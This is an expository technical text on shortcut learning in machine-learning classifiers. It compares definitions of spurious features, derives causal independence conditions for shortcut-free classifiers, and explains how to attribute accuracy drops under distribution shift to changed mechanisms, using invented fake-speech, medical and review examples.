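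In another version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. Networks trained on these pictures learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures, 0.86 on pictures with no watermark, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Condition 1 gives the right answer for both versions, because the watermark was associated with the label only in the second.

### Other ways to draw the line

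Few researchers define shortcuts with a causal graph. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" and found very few that relied on causal theory. They found four other objections to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it doesn't generalise, a human wouldn't use it, or using it does harm. These objections don't always apply together. For example, a feature that no human would notice may still generalise well.

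One formal alternative, from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. In training, the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning then means relying on the spurious feature.

Tanaka and colleagues' own task is unusual in that mathematics determines what is irrelevant. They predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better at minimising a function, using numerical features of that function. Some algorithms, such as CMA-ES, use only the order of the function's values. Stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect the search, but it changes many of the features. When they stretched the values, the R² (the share of variation explained) of a model with all the features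 fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching can't change stayed at 0.45. The right answers didn't change, so the drop had to come from information that the algorithms don't use.

However, this definition is too strict for detectors A and B. In the new corpus, the silence rule is still correct 70% of the time. When the voice trace indicates a fake on a clean line, the probability that the recording is fake is 90%. A short silence raises this to about 95%, and a long one lowers it to about 79%. Silence still adds information in deployment, so the definition doesn't count it as spurious, even though detector A lost 20 percentage points by relying on it.

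Loosening the definition to cover any feature whose contribution has changed would also count good features as shortcuts whenever the label frequencies change. In the earlier example, a positive result on the medical test became much less reliable when the disease became rarer, although nothing was wrong with the test.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, avoid both the causal graph and the second dataset. They define a shortcut relative to a particular model and a second feature, using pairs of inputs on which the two features conflict. For coloured digits with the classes "below 5" and "5 or above", the calculation goes as follows:

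1. Take pairs that differ in colour but not in digit class. Find the share to which the model gives the same answer, and subtract the share with the same label.
2. Do the same for pairs that differ in digit class but not in colour.
3. Subtract the colour result from the digit result and halve the difference. This is the shortcut bias, and colour is a shortcut if it is above zero.

A model that uses only colour scores 0 − 1 = −1 on the colour pairs and 1 − 0 = 1 on the digit pairs, so its shortcut bias is 1. A model that always uses the digit scores 0 on both and has no shortcut bias.

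This definition measures a preference in the model's answers, so a feature that the model encodes but ignores doesn't count as a shortcut. But the definition covers too much. Li and colleagues prove that if some core feature matches the label exactly, then any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. For example, a model's own output qualifies as a feature, and the model always follows its output when that output conflicts with the true label. Detector B's errors on a noisy line would therefore count as a shortcut too, and the definition would no longer make the distinction we need for a diagnosis.

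Other definitions use the causal graph. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines a shortcut as a feature connected to the label in training by at least one open path that is not conserved in deployment. In the paper's main example, COVID-19 affects which hospital admits a patient, and the hospital puts its watermark on the X-ray. The watermark is a shortcut because a new hospital will use a different one or none. Li and colleagues summarise this view as saying that a shortcut's correlation with the label is non-causal, which is not quite right, because the label causes the watermark in this example.

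Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, instead ask how an attribute A relates to the label Y within the training data. Write X_⊥ for the part of the input X that A does not affect. The association between A and Y is *purely spurious* if

Y ⊥ X | X_⊥, A

so that once we know A and the part of the input it leaves alone, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and A is whether the review is positive. If book reviews tend to be more positive, and book buyers are also more willing to mark any review as helpful, the type of product is a common cause, and the association can be purely spurious. If enthusiastic customers write longer and more detailed reviews, then enthusiasm really does make reviews more helpful, and the association is not purely spurious.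 In mixed cases, Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependence is acceptable for the task.

These definitions mix two ideas that *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates. A correlation can be non-causal, and it can be non-robust, meaning that it fails in other settings. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not, so the correlation with "pizza" is non-causal. It is also likely to be non-robust, because some reviewers may dislike pizza, whereas few would use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein argues that the two properties often occur together because complex systems consist of fairly independent parts, and a change of setting usually alters only a few of them. A new setting is more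 likely to change how often people praise pizza than what "amazing" means, but this pattern has exceptions.

### Stable confounding

Clark and colleagues describe a hypothetical exception from medicine. A genetic disposition causes behavioural symptoms, which lead to a diagnosis. The disposition also causes a brain change that shows up in scans. The brain change doesn't cause the diagnosis or result from it, so the association is pure confounding. Both links are biological, however, and we would expect them to hold in other groups of patients. If genetic sequencing is too expensive, a model that predicts the diagnosis from scans could be very useful.

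In a simpler case from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness can help predict the tide even though neither influences the other.

Suppose a classifier relies on the brain change, and nothing else in the scan is related to the diagnosis. The definitions disagree about whether this is a shortcut:

| Criterion | Is the brain change a shortcut? | Why |
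|---|---|---|
| The association is non-causal | Yes | A common cause produces it |
| It is purely spurious (Veitch and colleagues) | Yes, if the analyst chooses the brain change as A | Given the brain change, the scan adds nothing about the diagnosis |
| The model wrongly prefers it (Li and colleagues) | Yes, unless it matches the diagnosis perfectly | The model gets patients wrong when the two conflict |
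| Its path to the label is not conserved (Bellamy and colleagues) | No | Both links hold in deployment |
| It adds information only in training (Tanaka and colleagues) | No | It still predicts the diagnosis in deployment |
| Confounded shortcut dependency (Rubio and colleagues) | Undecided | Somebody must first classify it as Z or C_d |

Fake-speech detection has the same structure. In Rubio and colleagues' graph, M causes both the label S and the voice trace, and the label doesn't cause the trace. If every non-causal association were a shortcut, the voice trace would be one too, and no legitimate evidence would be left. Treating S as only a summary of M doesn't distinguish the trace from the silence, because what the label describes would then in effect cause both.

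Stability is the better criterion for explaining a drop in accuracy, because an association that still holds can't have lowered the score. Experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues also support this. They created shortcuts through the label itself, a common cause, and selection, each in three text datasets. Penalising unstable associations improved accuracy on the reversed test data in all nine cases, so how a shortcut arose mattered less than whether its strength had varied during training. An analyst who cares about fairness, or who wants to discover what causes a disease, may still have good reasons to reject a stable correlation.

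"Stable" still needs a precise meaning, and Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define a conserved path quantitatively. Suppose that 80% of people with the genetic disposition get the diagnosis, against 10% of others, and that the brain change appears in 90% of people with the disposition and 10% of others. If half of the patients have the disposition, 73% of those with the brain change have the diagnosis. If only 10% of patients have the disposition, the figure falls to 45%. The marker is then much less reliable, although both causal links are as strong as before. It seems best to count the links as conserved and attribute the drop to the lower frequency of the common cause, because a classifier that relied on a direct effect of the disease would be open to the same kind of change.

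Whether a path is conserved also depends on where the model will be used. The hospital watermark is a shortcut if the model will move to a fifth hospital, but not if it stays in the four hospitals that supplied its training data and these keep their watermarks and their mix of patients. Developers therefore have to name the intended settings before they can classify a feature. The training data may be little help, because an artefact that has not yet varied looks the same in them as a stable biological marker. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the inserted tokens equally reliable in both training environments, their method had no instability to detect and behaved like ordinary training.

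## Deriving the independences a shortcut-free classifier should satisfy

After deciding that a classifier should not rely on some attribute, an analyst needs to find a condition that every classifier ignoring the attribute must satisfy. The condition can involve only variables recorded in ordinary labelled data, and the causal graph determines which condition is right. Below, A is the suspect attribute, Y is the label, X is the input and f(X) is the classifier's output.

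### Counterfactual invariance

A classifier ignores A if its answer would have been the same had A been different. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. Write X(a) for the input we would have seen if A had been a, with everything else left alone. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

for all values a and a′. (Veitch and colleagues write Z for the attribute, which is not the Z of the fake-speech graph.) Detector B is invariant to the opening silence. Detector A is not, since lengthening a short silence changes its answer from "fake" to "real".

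Ordinary datasets never contain both X(a) and X(a′), because each recording has only one opening silence. Creating the missing version can be hard. For example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, study reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. They want scores that don't depend on length, but it is unclear what a response of length 100 would have been at length 50.

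Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that don't mention X(a). They divide the input into three parts:

- X_⊥ is the part that A does not affect.
- X_A is the part that A affects and that has no causal link to the label.
- X_both is the part that A affects and that also has a causal link to the label.

In the earlier example of helpful product reviews, where A is whether the review is positive, the topic may belong to X_⊥, and the extra detail that an enthusiastic customer adds belongs to X_both. The derivation needs only the places of these parts in the graph, so we don't have to locate them in the text. An invariant classifier f can depend only on X_⊥, so if the graph implies that X_⊥ is independent of A, either unconditionally or given other variables, the same must hold for f(X).

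### Three results from d-separation

In anti-causal prediction, the label causes the relevant parts of the input: Y → X_⊥ and Y → X_both ← A. The attribute may also be associated with the label through a common cause or through selection. Every path from X_⊥ to A begins X_⊥ ← Y. Since an arrow leaves Y towards X_⊥, two arrowheads cannot meet at Y, and conditioning on Y blocks every path. An invariant classifier therefore satisfies

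f(X) ⊥ A | Y

In causal prediction, the arrows run into the label: X_⊥ → Y and A → X_both → Y. If A and Y also share a common cause U, there are two paths to check, X_⊥ → Y ← U → A and X_⊥ → Y ← X_both ← A. Arrowheads meet at Y on both, so both are blocked as long as we do not condition on Y. If there is no selection, an invariant classifier satisfies

f(X) ⊥ A

Conditioning on the label here would be a mistake. In an invented example, half the reviews on a site are detailed and half are about books, and the two properties are independent. Reviews of books are always positive and the others are always negative. Readers label a review "helpful" if it is detailed or about a book. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews, whatever their tone, predicts it for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers labeled helpful, it predicts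 "helpful" for 50% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones, because readers find a negative review helpful only if it is detailed. Comparing reviews with the same label would therefore make this classifier appear to use tone.

The last case is causal prediction with selection and no confounding. Suppose the site deletes negative reviews that readers did not find helpful. Write S for whether a review stays on the site. The path X_⊥ → Y → S ← A is open, since everything in the dataset has passed the selection, and the surviving negative reviews are unusually detailed. Conditioning on Y blocks this path but opens X_⊥ → Y ← X_both ← A. Veitch and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the association is purely spurious, so that X_both gives no further information about the label once X_⊥ and A are known. The second path then carries no association, and the condition is again

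f(X) ⊥ A | Y

If causal data have both confounding and selection, neither condition follows. S is an effect of Y, so selection already opens the path through the common cause, and conditioning on Y doesn't close it.

### The two detectors

Fake-speech detection is anti-causal, so the right comparison is between recordings with the same label. In the invented training corpus, each detector calls the following shares of recordings fake:

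| Recordings | Detector A (silence) | Detector B (voice trace) |
|---|---|---|
| All with a short silence | 100% | 82% |
| All with a long silence | 0% | 18% |
| Fake, short silence | 100% | 90% |
| Fake, long silence | 0% | 90% |
| Real, short silence | 100% | 10% |
| Real, long silence | 0% | 10% |

Detector B ignores the silence, yet it labels as fake 82% of the recordings with a short silence, which suggests a fake, and only 18% of the others. Of the recordings with a short silence, 90% are fake and B detects 90% of those, which gives 81%. The other 10% are real, and B wrongly labels a tenth of them as fake, which adds 1%. Within each true class, B labels the same share of recordings as fake whether the silence is short or not. An unconditional test would therefore wrongly flag detector B, while a test that conditions on the true class flags only detector A.

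For any detector that ignores the silence, the unconditional gap is

(share of fakes called fake − share of real recordings called fake) × (share of fakes among short silences − share of fakes among long silences)

For B, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A perfect detector would have a larger gap, 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the unconditional test penalises accuracy. The product is zero only if the detector is uninformative or if silence and label are unrelated. An informative classifier therefore can't satisfy both conditions when A is associated with Y.

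Reweighting the data can remove the second factor. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) gives each case the weight P(Y)P(A) / P(Y, A), which makes the label and the attribute independent. Fakes with a long silence make up 5% of the corpus but would make up 25% if silence and label were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 5. Fakes with a short silence get a weight of about 0.56. After reweighting, B labels 50% of the recordings with either kind of silence as fake, while A still labels 100% of those with one kind and 0% of those with the other. Unconditional independence is now the right condition for this anti-causal task. The method needs every combination of label and attribute to occur in the data, and large weights on a few rare recordings make the estimates noisy.

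The conditional comparison also separates the two reasons for a drop in accuracy. On the noisy line, B labels 70% of the fakes and 30% of the real recordings as fake, regardless of the silence, so it passes even though its accuracy has fallen to 70%. Detector A fails on the original test set, even though its accuracy there is still 90%.

### Four relations and one impossibility theorem

Kaur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four relations an attribute can have to the label, using their causal features X_c in place of X_⊥. The table gives the conditions for data in which the environment, such as the hospital, is unrelated to X_c.

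| Relation of A to the label | Causal prediction | Anti-causal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | f(X) ⊥ A, with or without conditioning on Y | f(X) ⊥ A, with or without conditioning on Y |
| Causal | f(X) ⊥ A given Y | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |
| Confounded | f(X) ⊥ A | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |
| Selected | f(X) ⊥ A given Y | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |

They then prove that no single independence is valid for every relation. For causal prediction, comparing two rows is enough to show this. If the label influences the attribute, the path X_c → Y → A is open unless we condition on Y, so the unconditional independence does not hold. If the label and the attribute share a cause C, the path X_c → Y ← C → A is closed unless we condition on Y, so the conditional independence does not hold. Any method that always enforces the same independence is therefore wrong for some datasets.

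The theorem is less discouraging for anti-causal prediction, where conditioning on the label is valid in all four rows. Someone testing a detector of fake speech therefore doesn't have to know whether the silence is causal, confounded or selected, although someone testing a model that predicts human readers' judgements does have to know this about the suspected shortcut.

A classifier that used only X_c would satisfy every independence that X_c satisfies, so a classifier that violates one must also depend on A. Kaur and colleagues argue that such a classifier's expected loss differs between some datasets with different P(A | Y), even if P(Y | X_c) is the same in both. Their result concerns cross-entropy loss, which penalises misplaced confidence and can change even when accuracy does not.

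### When the environment matters

The conditions in the table fail if the environment E is correlated with the causal features, because this opens a path from X_c through E to A. Suppose one hospital stains its tissue slides darker and also sees larger tumours. A classifier that uses only tumour size will detect a larger share of the tumours on dark slides, because they are larger. Comparing only slides that contain tumours doesn't remove this gap, but comparing slides within one hospital does.

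Conditioning on E as well fixes this. The condition becomes f(X) ⊥ A | E for confounded attributes in causal prediction, and f(X) ⊥ A | Y, E for causal and selected attributes. Kaur and colleagues recommend including E whenever it may be correlated with the causal features. In small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, different environments contain different toys, and conditioning on E during training raised accuracy on a new environment from 79.7% to 85.4%. The gain was less than one percentage point on coloured digits, where all environments contain the same kinds of digits.

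Conditioning on the environment can reveal shortcut use only if the attribute varies within each environment. In Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, each hospital has its own style of metal token. The style doesn't vary within a hospital, so even a classifier that relied entirely on the token would satisfy the condition. Pooling the hospitals does not help, because their patients differ.

### When conditioning on the label is not enough

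Veitch and colleagues note a related limitation of their graphs, which assume that A and X_⊥ have no common cause beyond those shown. This assumption can fail even when the data come from a single environment.

The fake-speech graph is an example, because the label does not record which system produced a fake. In the earlier case, two synthesisers leave a voice trace in 95% and 55% of their recordings. If the first never leaves an opening silence and the second always does, a detector that flags exactly the recordings with a trace will catch 95% of the fakes without the silence and 55% of those with it. It therefore fails the conditional test by 40 percentage points, although it ignores the silence.

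Conditioning on the generating system would block this path. This is possible for many of the ASVspoof recordings, since Rubio and colleagues could compare silences system by system. But in the example, silence never varies within a system, so conditioning would leave nothing to compare, as with the hospital tokens.

Portable scanners cause a similar problem in the chest X-rays. Severe pneumonia makes the lungs look worse and a portable scan more likely. The label comes from a report on the image, so it is downstream of the image and does not block the path lungs ← pneumonia → portable scanner. A classifier that read only the lungs could therefore predict pneumonia more often on portable images, even among images from the same hospital with the same label. Blocking the path would require a record of the pneumonia and its severity that did not come from the image.

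The condition for reward models depends on the same kind of assumption. In Wang and colleagues' graph, response length can bias the human judgement, and they derive that an invariant score must be independent of length. However, the reward model reads the prompt as well as the response. If difficult questions get longer answers and more often wrong ones, an accurate score will correlate with length even if length has no influence on the score. Wang and colleagues also test a version that applies the condition separately to preferred and rejected responses.

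Selection can depend on the input instead of the label, and this requires a condition of a different form. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe a bank that has repayment records only for its own customers, who chose the bank partly because of their finances and partly because of their social group. The path X_⊥ → S ← A is open, and conditioning on repayment does not block it. What the graph implies instead is Y ⊥ A | X_⊥. If f(X) keeps all the information in X_⊥ about repayment, it should satisfy

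Y ⊥ A | f(X)

which means that customers with the same prediction repay equally often in every group. The qualification about information matters. A classifier that gives every customer the same answer is perfectly invariant, but it fails this condition if repayment rates differ between the groups.

Anthis and Veitch test how much the choice of condition matters, using income data with a simulated social group. They create three biased datasets: one in which the group affects how the label is recorded, one with selection on the label, and one with selection on the input. The matching conditions are, respectively, f(X) ⊥ A, f(X) ⊥ A | Y and Y ⊥ A | f(X), which fairness researchers call demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. In each dataset, they measure how much a predictor built to be counterfactually invariant violates each of the three conditions. The predictor violated the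 matching condition by at most 0.004 (on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap) and the other two by between 0.08 and 0.82. So even an invariant predictor can easily show a large gap when tested against the wrong condition.

### Passing without being invariant

If the graph is right, failing the appropriate test rules out counterfactual invariance, but it does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. Veitch and colleagues give an abstract example in which the input is 1 only when both Y and A are 1. For instance, a crackle in the lungs might be audible only if the patient has pneumonia (Y) and the microphone is good (A). Predicting pneumonia from the crackle is sensible with any microphone, but the prediction depends on the microphone, so it violates invariance. The only invariant predictor here gives everyone the same answer. Detector B would also fail the test if the analyst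 chose line noise as the suspect attribute.

A classifier can also pass these independence tests and still depend on the attribute. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that independence alone puts no bound on how often a classifier's output would change if the attribute changed. Their simplest model has an attribute A that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an independent coin toss U, and an output that is 1 exactly when A and U differ. The output is 1 half the time for either value of A, so it is independent of A, but changing A with U fixed always changes the output.

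That model is useless as a classifier, but an accurate one can pass the conditional test and still use the shortcut. Suppose fake speech contains two voice traces, each of which indicates the correct label 90% of the time, with independent errors given the label. A detector uses the first trace after a short silence and the second after a long one. With either silence, it catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real recordings, so it passes the conditional test exactly. Yet switching between a short and a long silence changes its answer whenever the traces disagree, which happens for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of recordings.

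The independence does limit how many outputs can change when A changes, once we also know how often the classifier gives each answer. In Fawkes and Evans' calculation for two values of A, if the output is 1 with probability p for both, the fraction of outputs that can change is at most 2 × min(p, 1 − p). When p = 0.5, all of them can change. If a detector calls 90% of fakes "fake" after either kind of silence, changing the silence can change at most 20% of its answers on fakes, as long as nothing else connects the silence to the rest of the recording. An accurate classifier that passes the conditional test is therefore much more constrained than the coin-toss model, though 20% is still a lot.

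The independence may matter more than exact invariance for explaining a drop in accuracy. The accuracy on fakes is an average of the accuracy after short silences and after long ones, weighted by how common each is. If the two accuracies are equal, changing the weights doesn't change the average. The detector with two traces therefore stays at 90% when silence becomes less predictive of the label, provided that recordings with the same label and silence are otherwise like they were before. Its accuracy can still fall if something else changes. For example, if line noise spoils only the second trace, accuracy falls only after long silences.

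The unconditional condition gives no such protection in confounded causal data. In the invented review site, the classifier that ignores tone classifies 75% of the reviews correctly, missing those that are helpful only because they are about books. If books rise from half of the reviews to 90%, its accuracy falls to 55% because the common cause has shifted, even though the classifier is perfectly invariant to tone.

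Veitch and colleagues accept that their independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Independence is a property of distributions, so it can't guarantee invariance in each individual case. Also, f(X) can be independent of A even when A influences f(X), for instance if some values of A never occur in the training data or if the graph omits a common cause of A and X. They think this gap is unavoidable with observational data, and defend their condition as "in some sense the closest proxy" available.

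They also have some evidence that the proxy is useful. In clothing reviews, they attached one of two suffixes to common words such as "the", so that the suffix was associated with the star rating. When they swapped the suffixes in every review, the predicted rating changed in 1.4% of reviews for a classifier trained with a penalty for violating f(X) ⊥ A | Y. The best result with the unconditional penalty, which doesn't match this anti-causal task, was 2.8%. This is encouraging for one language model and one simple change to the text, but Fawkes and Evans' result means that it need not hold for others.

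The weight a passed test deserves depends partly on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph implies it and never because effects happen to cancel out. Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness and conclude that the matching condition is equivalent to invariance. A common argument for the assumption is that exact cancellation has probability zero in a discrete causal model picked at random. Fawkes and Evans reply that exactly invariant models also have probability zero among the discrete models that already satisfy the independences. Neither calculation describes a real classifier very well, because training is not a random draw. Faithfulness seems hardest to defend for a classifier trained to pass the test, since that training rewards independence whether it comes from ignoring the attribute or from effects that cancel.

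## Finding which part of the process changed and how much of the drop it explains

Testing whether a classifier's answers satisfy an independence condition can reveal that the classifier depends on an attribute, but to find what changed between the training data and the new data, we have to compare the two datasets one mechanism at a time. Comparing them one variable at a time is not enough, because a change in one mechanism also alters every variable downstream of it. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a service whose users become less or more active because a larger share of them are young. If users of each age behave as before, only the mechanism that determines their ages has changed.

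### Testing each mechanism for change

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, turn this idea into a statistical test. For each variable U in the causal graph, they test the hypothesis that

P(U | causes of U, E = 0) = P(U | causes of U, E = 1)

where the environment E is 0 for the training data and 1 for the new data. Rejecting the hypothesis means adding an arrow from E to U. The test has three steps:

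1. Train a classifier to tell which environment a case comes from, using only the causes of U.
2. Use its output to weight the cases, so that each combination of causes is equally common in both environments.
3. Compare the weighted means of U with a t-test, and repeat this on resampled data to make the result more stable.

Suppose that at each of two hospitals, a disease affects 10% of young patients and 50% of old ones. If 80% of patients are young at the first hospital and 20% at the second, the overall disease rates are 18% and 42%. Weighting the patients so that half are young at each hospital makes both rates 30%. The test therefore detects a change in the age distribution but not in the disease rate given age.

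Images have too many dimensions for a comparison of means, so Schrouff and colleagues replace each image with a summary, such as the output of a model trained to predict the label. If the distribution of the images given their causes is unchanged, so is the distribution of any summary of them given those causes. But the summary's distribution can also stay the same when the images' distribution changes, so the test can't detect a change that the summary leaves out.

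Their main data are photographs from a skin-care service in the United States. They trained a model on these to recognise 26 common conditions (plus "other"), then applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. In their graph, age and sex affect both the condition and the photographs, and the condition also affects the photographs.

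Schrouff and colleagues first checked the test on data where they knew the answer. When they compared random samples of the American data with each other, the test wrongly found a change in 2% to 8.5% of runs, close to the intended 5%. They then removed some of the younger acne patients, which raised the average age of the acne cases by about ten years. The test correctly found changes in age and in how common acne was at a given age, and no change in the photographs given the condition, age and sex.

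All three mechanisms had changed between the United States and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44, against 40), and three conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For instance, among older women with one of the conditions, the median number of photographs per case was three in the American data and five in the Colombian.

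A second study used hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The training patients came from general units and the new patients from cardiac units. The tests found changes in the patients' age and sex, in their earlier illnesses given age and sex, and in their treatments given all of these. They found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in length of stay, when comparing patients with the same values for the causes of each. But the data left out the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main driver of all these variables. Several of the arrows from E may therefore be due to this one missing variable.

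### Changes that the test can miss

Another check by Schrouff and colleagues shows a weakness of the method. They randomly shuffled each case's labels among the conditions, so the pictures labelled "acne" no longer mostly showed acne. This changed P(photograph | label, age, sex), but the test missed it. The test flagged 19 of the 27 labels and found no change in the photographs. Schrouff and colleagues took this to be correct because nobody had altered the photographs.

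Comparing overall means can miss such changes even in a simple case. In the invented speech corpora, half the recordings are fake. The opening silence is short in 90% of the training fakes and 10% of the real training recordings, so it is short in 50% of all training recordings. In the new corpus, it is short in 70% of the fakes and 30% of the real recordings, which is also 50% overall. The test would therefore miss the change that lowered detector A's accuracy. Comparing the corpora separately for fake and real recordings reveals it.

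Schrouff and colleagues also warn that the test's power depends on the number and quality of the samples. They recommend using it to find possible problems, not to establish that a mechanism has stayed the same.

### From a changed mechanism to its share of the drop

A mechanism can change a lot without affecting a particular classifier. The silences in the new speech corpus are very different, but detector B doesn't use them, so the change doesn't lower its performance. We therefore also want to know how much of the drop each change explains.

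Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, attribute a change in a distribution to mechanisms by replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones in turn. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the same idea to a classifier's performance. Their method needs a causal graph in which every variable is recorded, and labelled cases from both environments. It also assumes that the mechanisms can change independently of one another. It works as follows:

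1. List the mechanisms in the graph.
2. For every subset of them, imagine data in which only those mechanisms have changed and the rest are as they were in training.
3. Estimate the classifier's performance on each of these imaginary datasets by reweighting the training cases.
4. For each mechanism, average the effect of changing it over every order in which the mechanisms could change.

The weight of a case in step 3 is a product with one factor for each changed mechanism. The factor is the probability of the variable given its causes in the new data, divided by the same probability in the old data. Estimating these probabilities directly is hard, especially for images, so Zhang and colleagues train two classifiers to tell new cases from old ones. One sees the variable and its causes, and the other sees only the causes. The factor is then

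w = [P(new | variable, causes) / P(old | variable, causes)] × [P(old | causes) / P(new | causes)]

The first ratio measures how typical the case is of the new data, and the second removes the part due to the causes.

The average in step 4 is called a Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the rule divides the change in performance among the mechanisms. Averaging is necessary because the effect of changing one mechanism can depend on which others have already changed. If the weights are exact, the shares add up to the total change in performance. A mechanism's share is zero if it has not changed or if its change never affects performance. A share can have the opposite sign from the total if that mechanism's change helped the classifier.

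### A detector that needs both cues

Suppose a detector calls a recording fake only if both the silence and the voice trace indicate a fake. Among fake recordings in the training corpus, each cue does so 90% of the time, independently of the other, so the detector catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of fakes. In the new corpus, the silence indicates a fake for only 50% of fakes, and the voice trace does so for only 70% because of a noisy line.

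| Silence | Voice trace | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old (0.9) | Old (0.9) | 0.81 |
| New (0.5) | Old (0.9) | 0.45 |
| Old (0.9) | New (0.7) | 0.63 |
| New (0.5) | New (0.7) | 0.35 |

Only the first and last rows describe data that exist. We estimate the second row by reweighting the training fakes. Those with a short silence get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and those with a long silence get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Every fake the detector caught had a short silence, so the detector's estimated success rate is 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.45.

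The total change is 0.35 − 0.81 = −0.46. If the silence changes first, performance falls by 0.36, then by another 0.10 when the voice trace changes. If the voice trace changes first, performance falls by 0.18, then by another 0.28 when the silence changes. Averaged over the two orders, the silence accounts for −0.32 of the change and the voice trace for −0.14.

Repairing one change would recover a different amount from its share of the drop. If the silences went back to their old pattern while the line stayed noisy, the detector would catch 63% of fakes instead of 35%, a gain of 0.28 compared with the silences' share of 0.32. Making only the line quieter would gain 0.10. Someone choosing between repairs needs these gains, which are calculated by undoing one change while the others remain. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026)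 estimate this kind of gain for faults in a company's data pipeline, accounting for changes in its customers.

The same method distinguishes detectors A and B when both the silence and the line have changed. It attributes A's whole drop to P(silence | label) and B's whole drop to the reading of the voice trace.

### Coloured digits, intensive care and tumour slides

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on ColoredMNIST, where they could change each mechanism separately. In their version, the label affects the colour, and the label and colour together determine the picture, so the mechanisms are P(label), P(colour | label) and P(picture | colour, label). In training, the colour agreed with the label 85% of the time and the digit 75% of the time, so an ordinary network was likely to rely on the colour.

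When only the link between colour and label changed, the method correctly attributed the whole drop in the ordinary network's accuracy to P(colour | label). For a second network, trained to minimise its error on the group of pictures where it did worst, the method attributed almost no drop to that mechanism. This network relied on the digits instead of colour, and its accuracy fell sharply when the digits became less reliable.

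They then repeated the analysis with an incorrect graph that had no arrows, so the mechanisms were P(label), P(colour) and P(picture). The analysis never attributed any of the drop to colour. When the two labels are equally common, half the pictures have each colour no matter how well colour predicts the label, so a change in the association between colour and label does not change P(colour). An analyst using this graph would have wrongly ruled out colour as the cause of the failure.

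In the intensive-care study, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict whether patients would die, using data from hospitals in the American Midwest, and tested it on only 250 patients in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age was one cause of the drop. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The change in age accounted for 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%.

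Adding older patients from the Midwest and retraining improved the score in the South by 10.8% and reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the few southern patients or on the two datasets merged. This is good evidence that the method found a useful repair, but it does not test the shares of the drop assigned to the other mechanisms, because their true values are unknown.

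For the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Zhang and colleagues trained one model at each of the five hospitals and tested it at the other four. Pathologists label the slides by looking at them, so the graph was image → label. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the loss in accuracy to a change in P(image) and little to a change in P(label | image). This suggests that differences in the hospitals' labelling standards were not the main problem. But P(image) depends on both the patients' tissue and how the hospital stains and scans it, so a model that had learned a hospital's stain as a shortcut could also lose accuracy when P(image) changes.

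### How precise the shares are

The estimated shares can be very noisy. In a simulation with only two variables, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true share of P(Y | X) was 0.169. With 1,000 cases, the typical error of their estimate was about 0.18, as large as the share itself. With 50,000 cases, it was about 0.04. The 250 southern patients in the intensive-care study are few by comparison, although the error depends on the problem. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with regression, so that the estimated shares can still be accurate in large samples if some of the fitted models are wrong.

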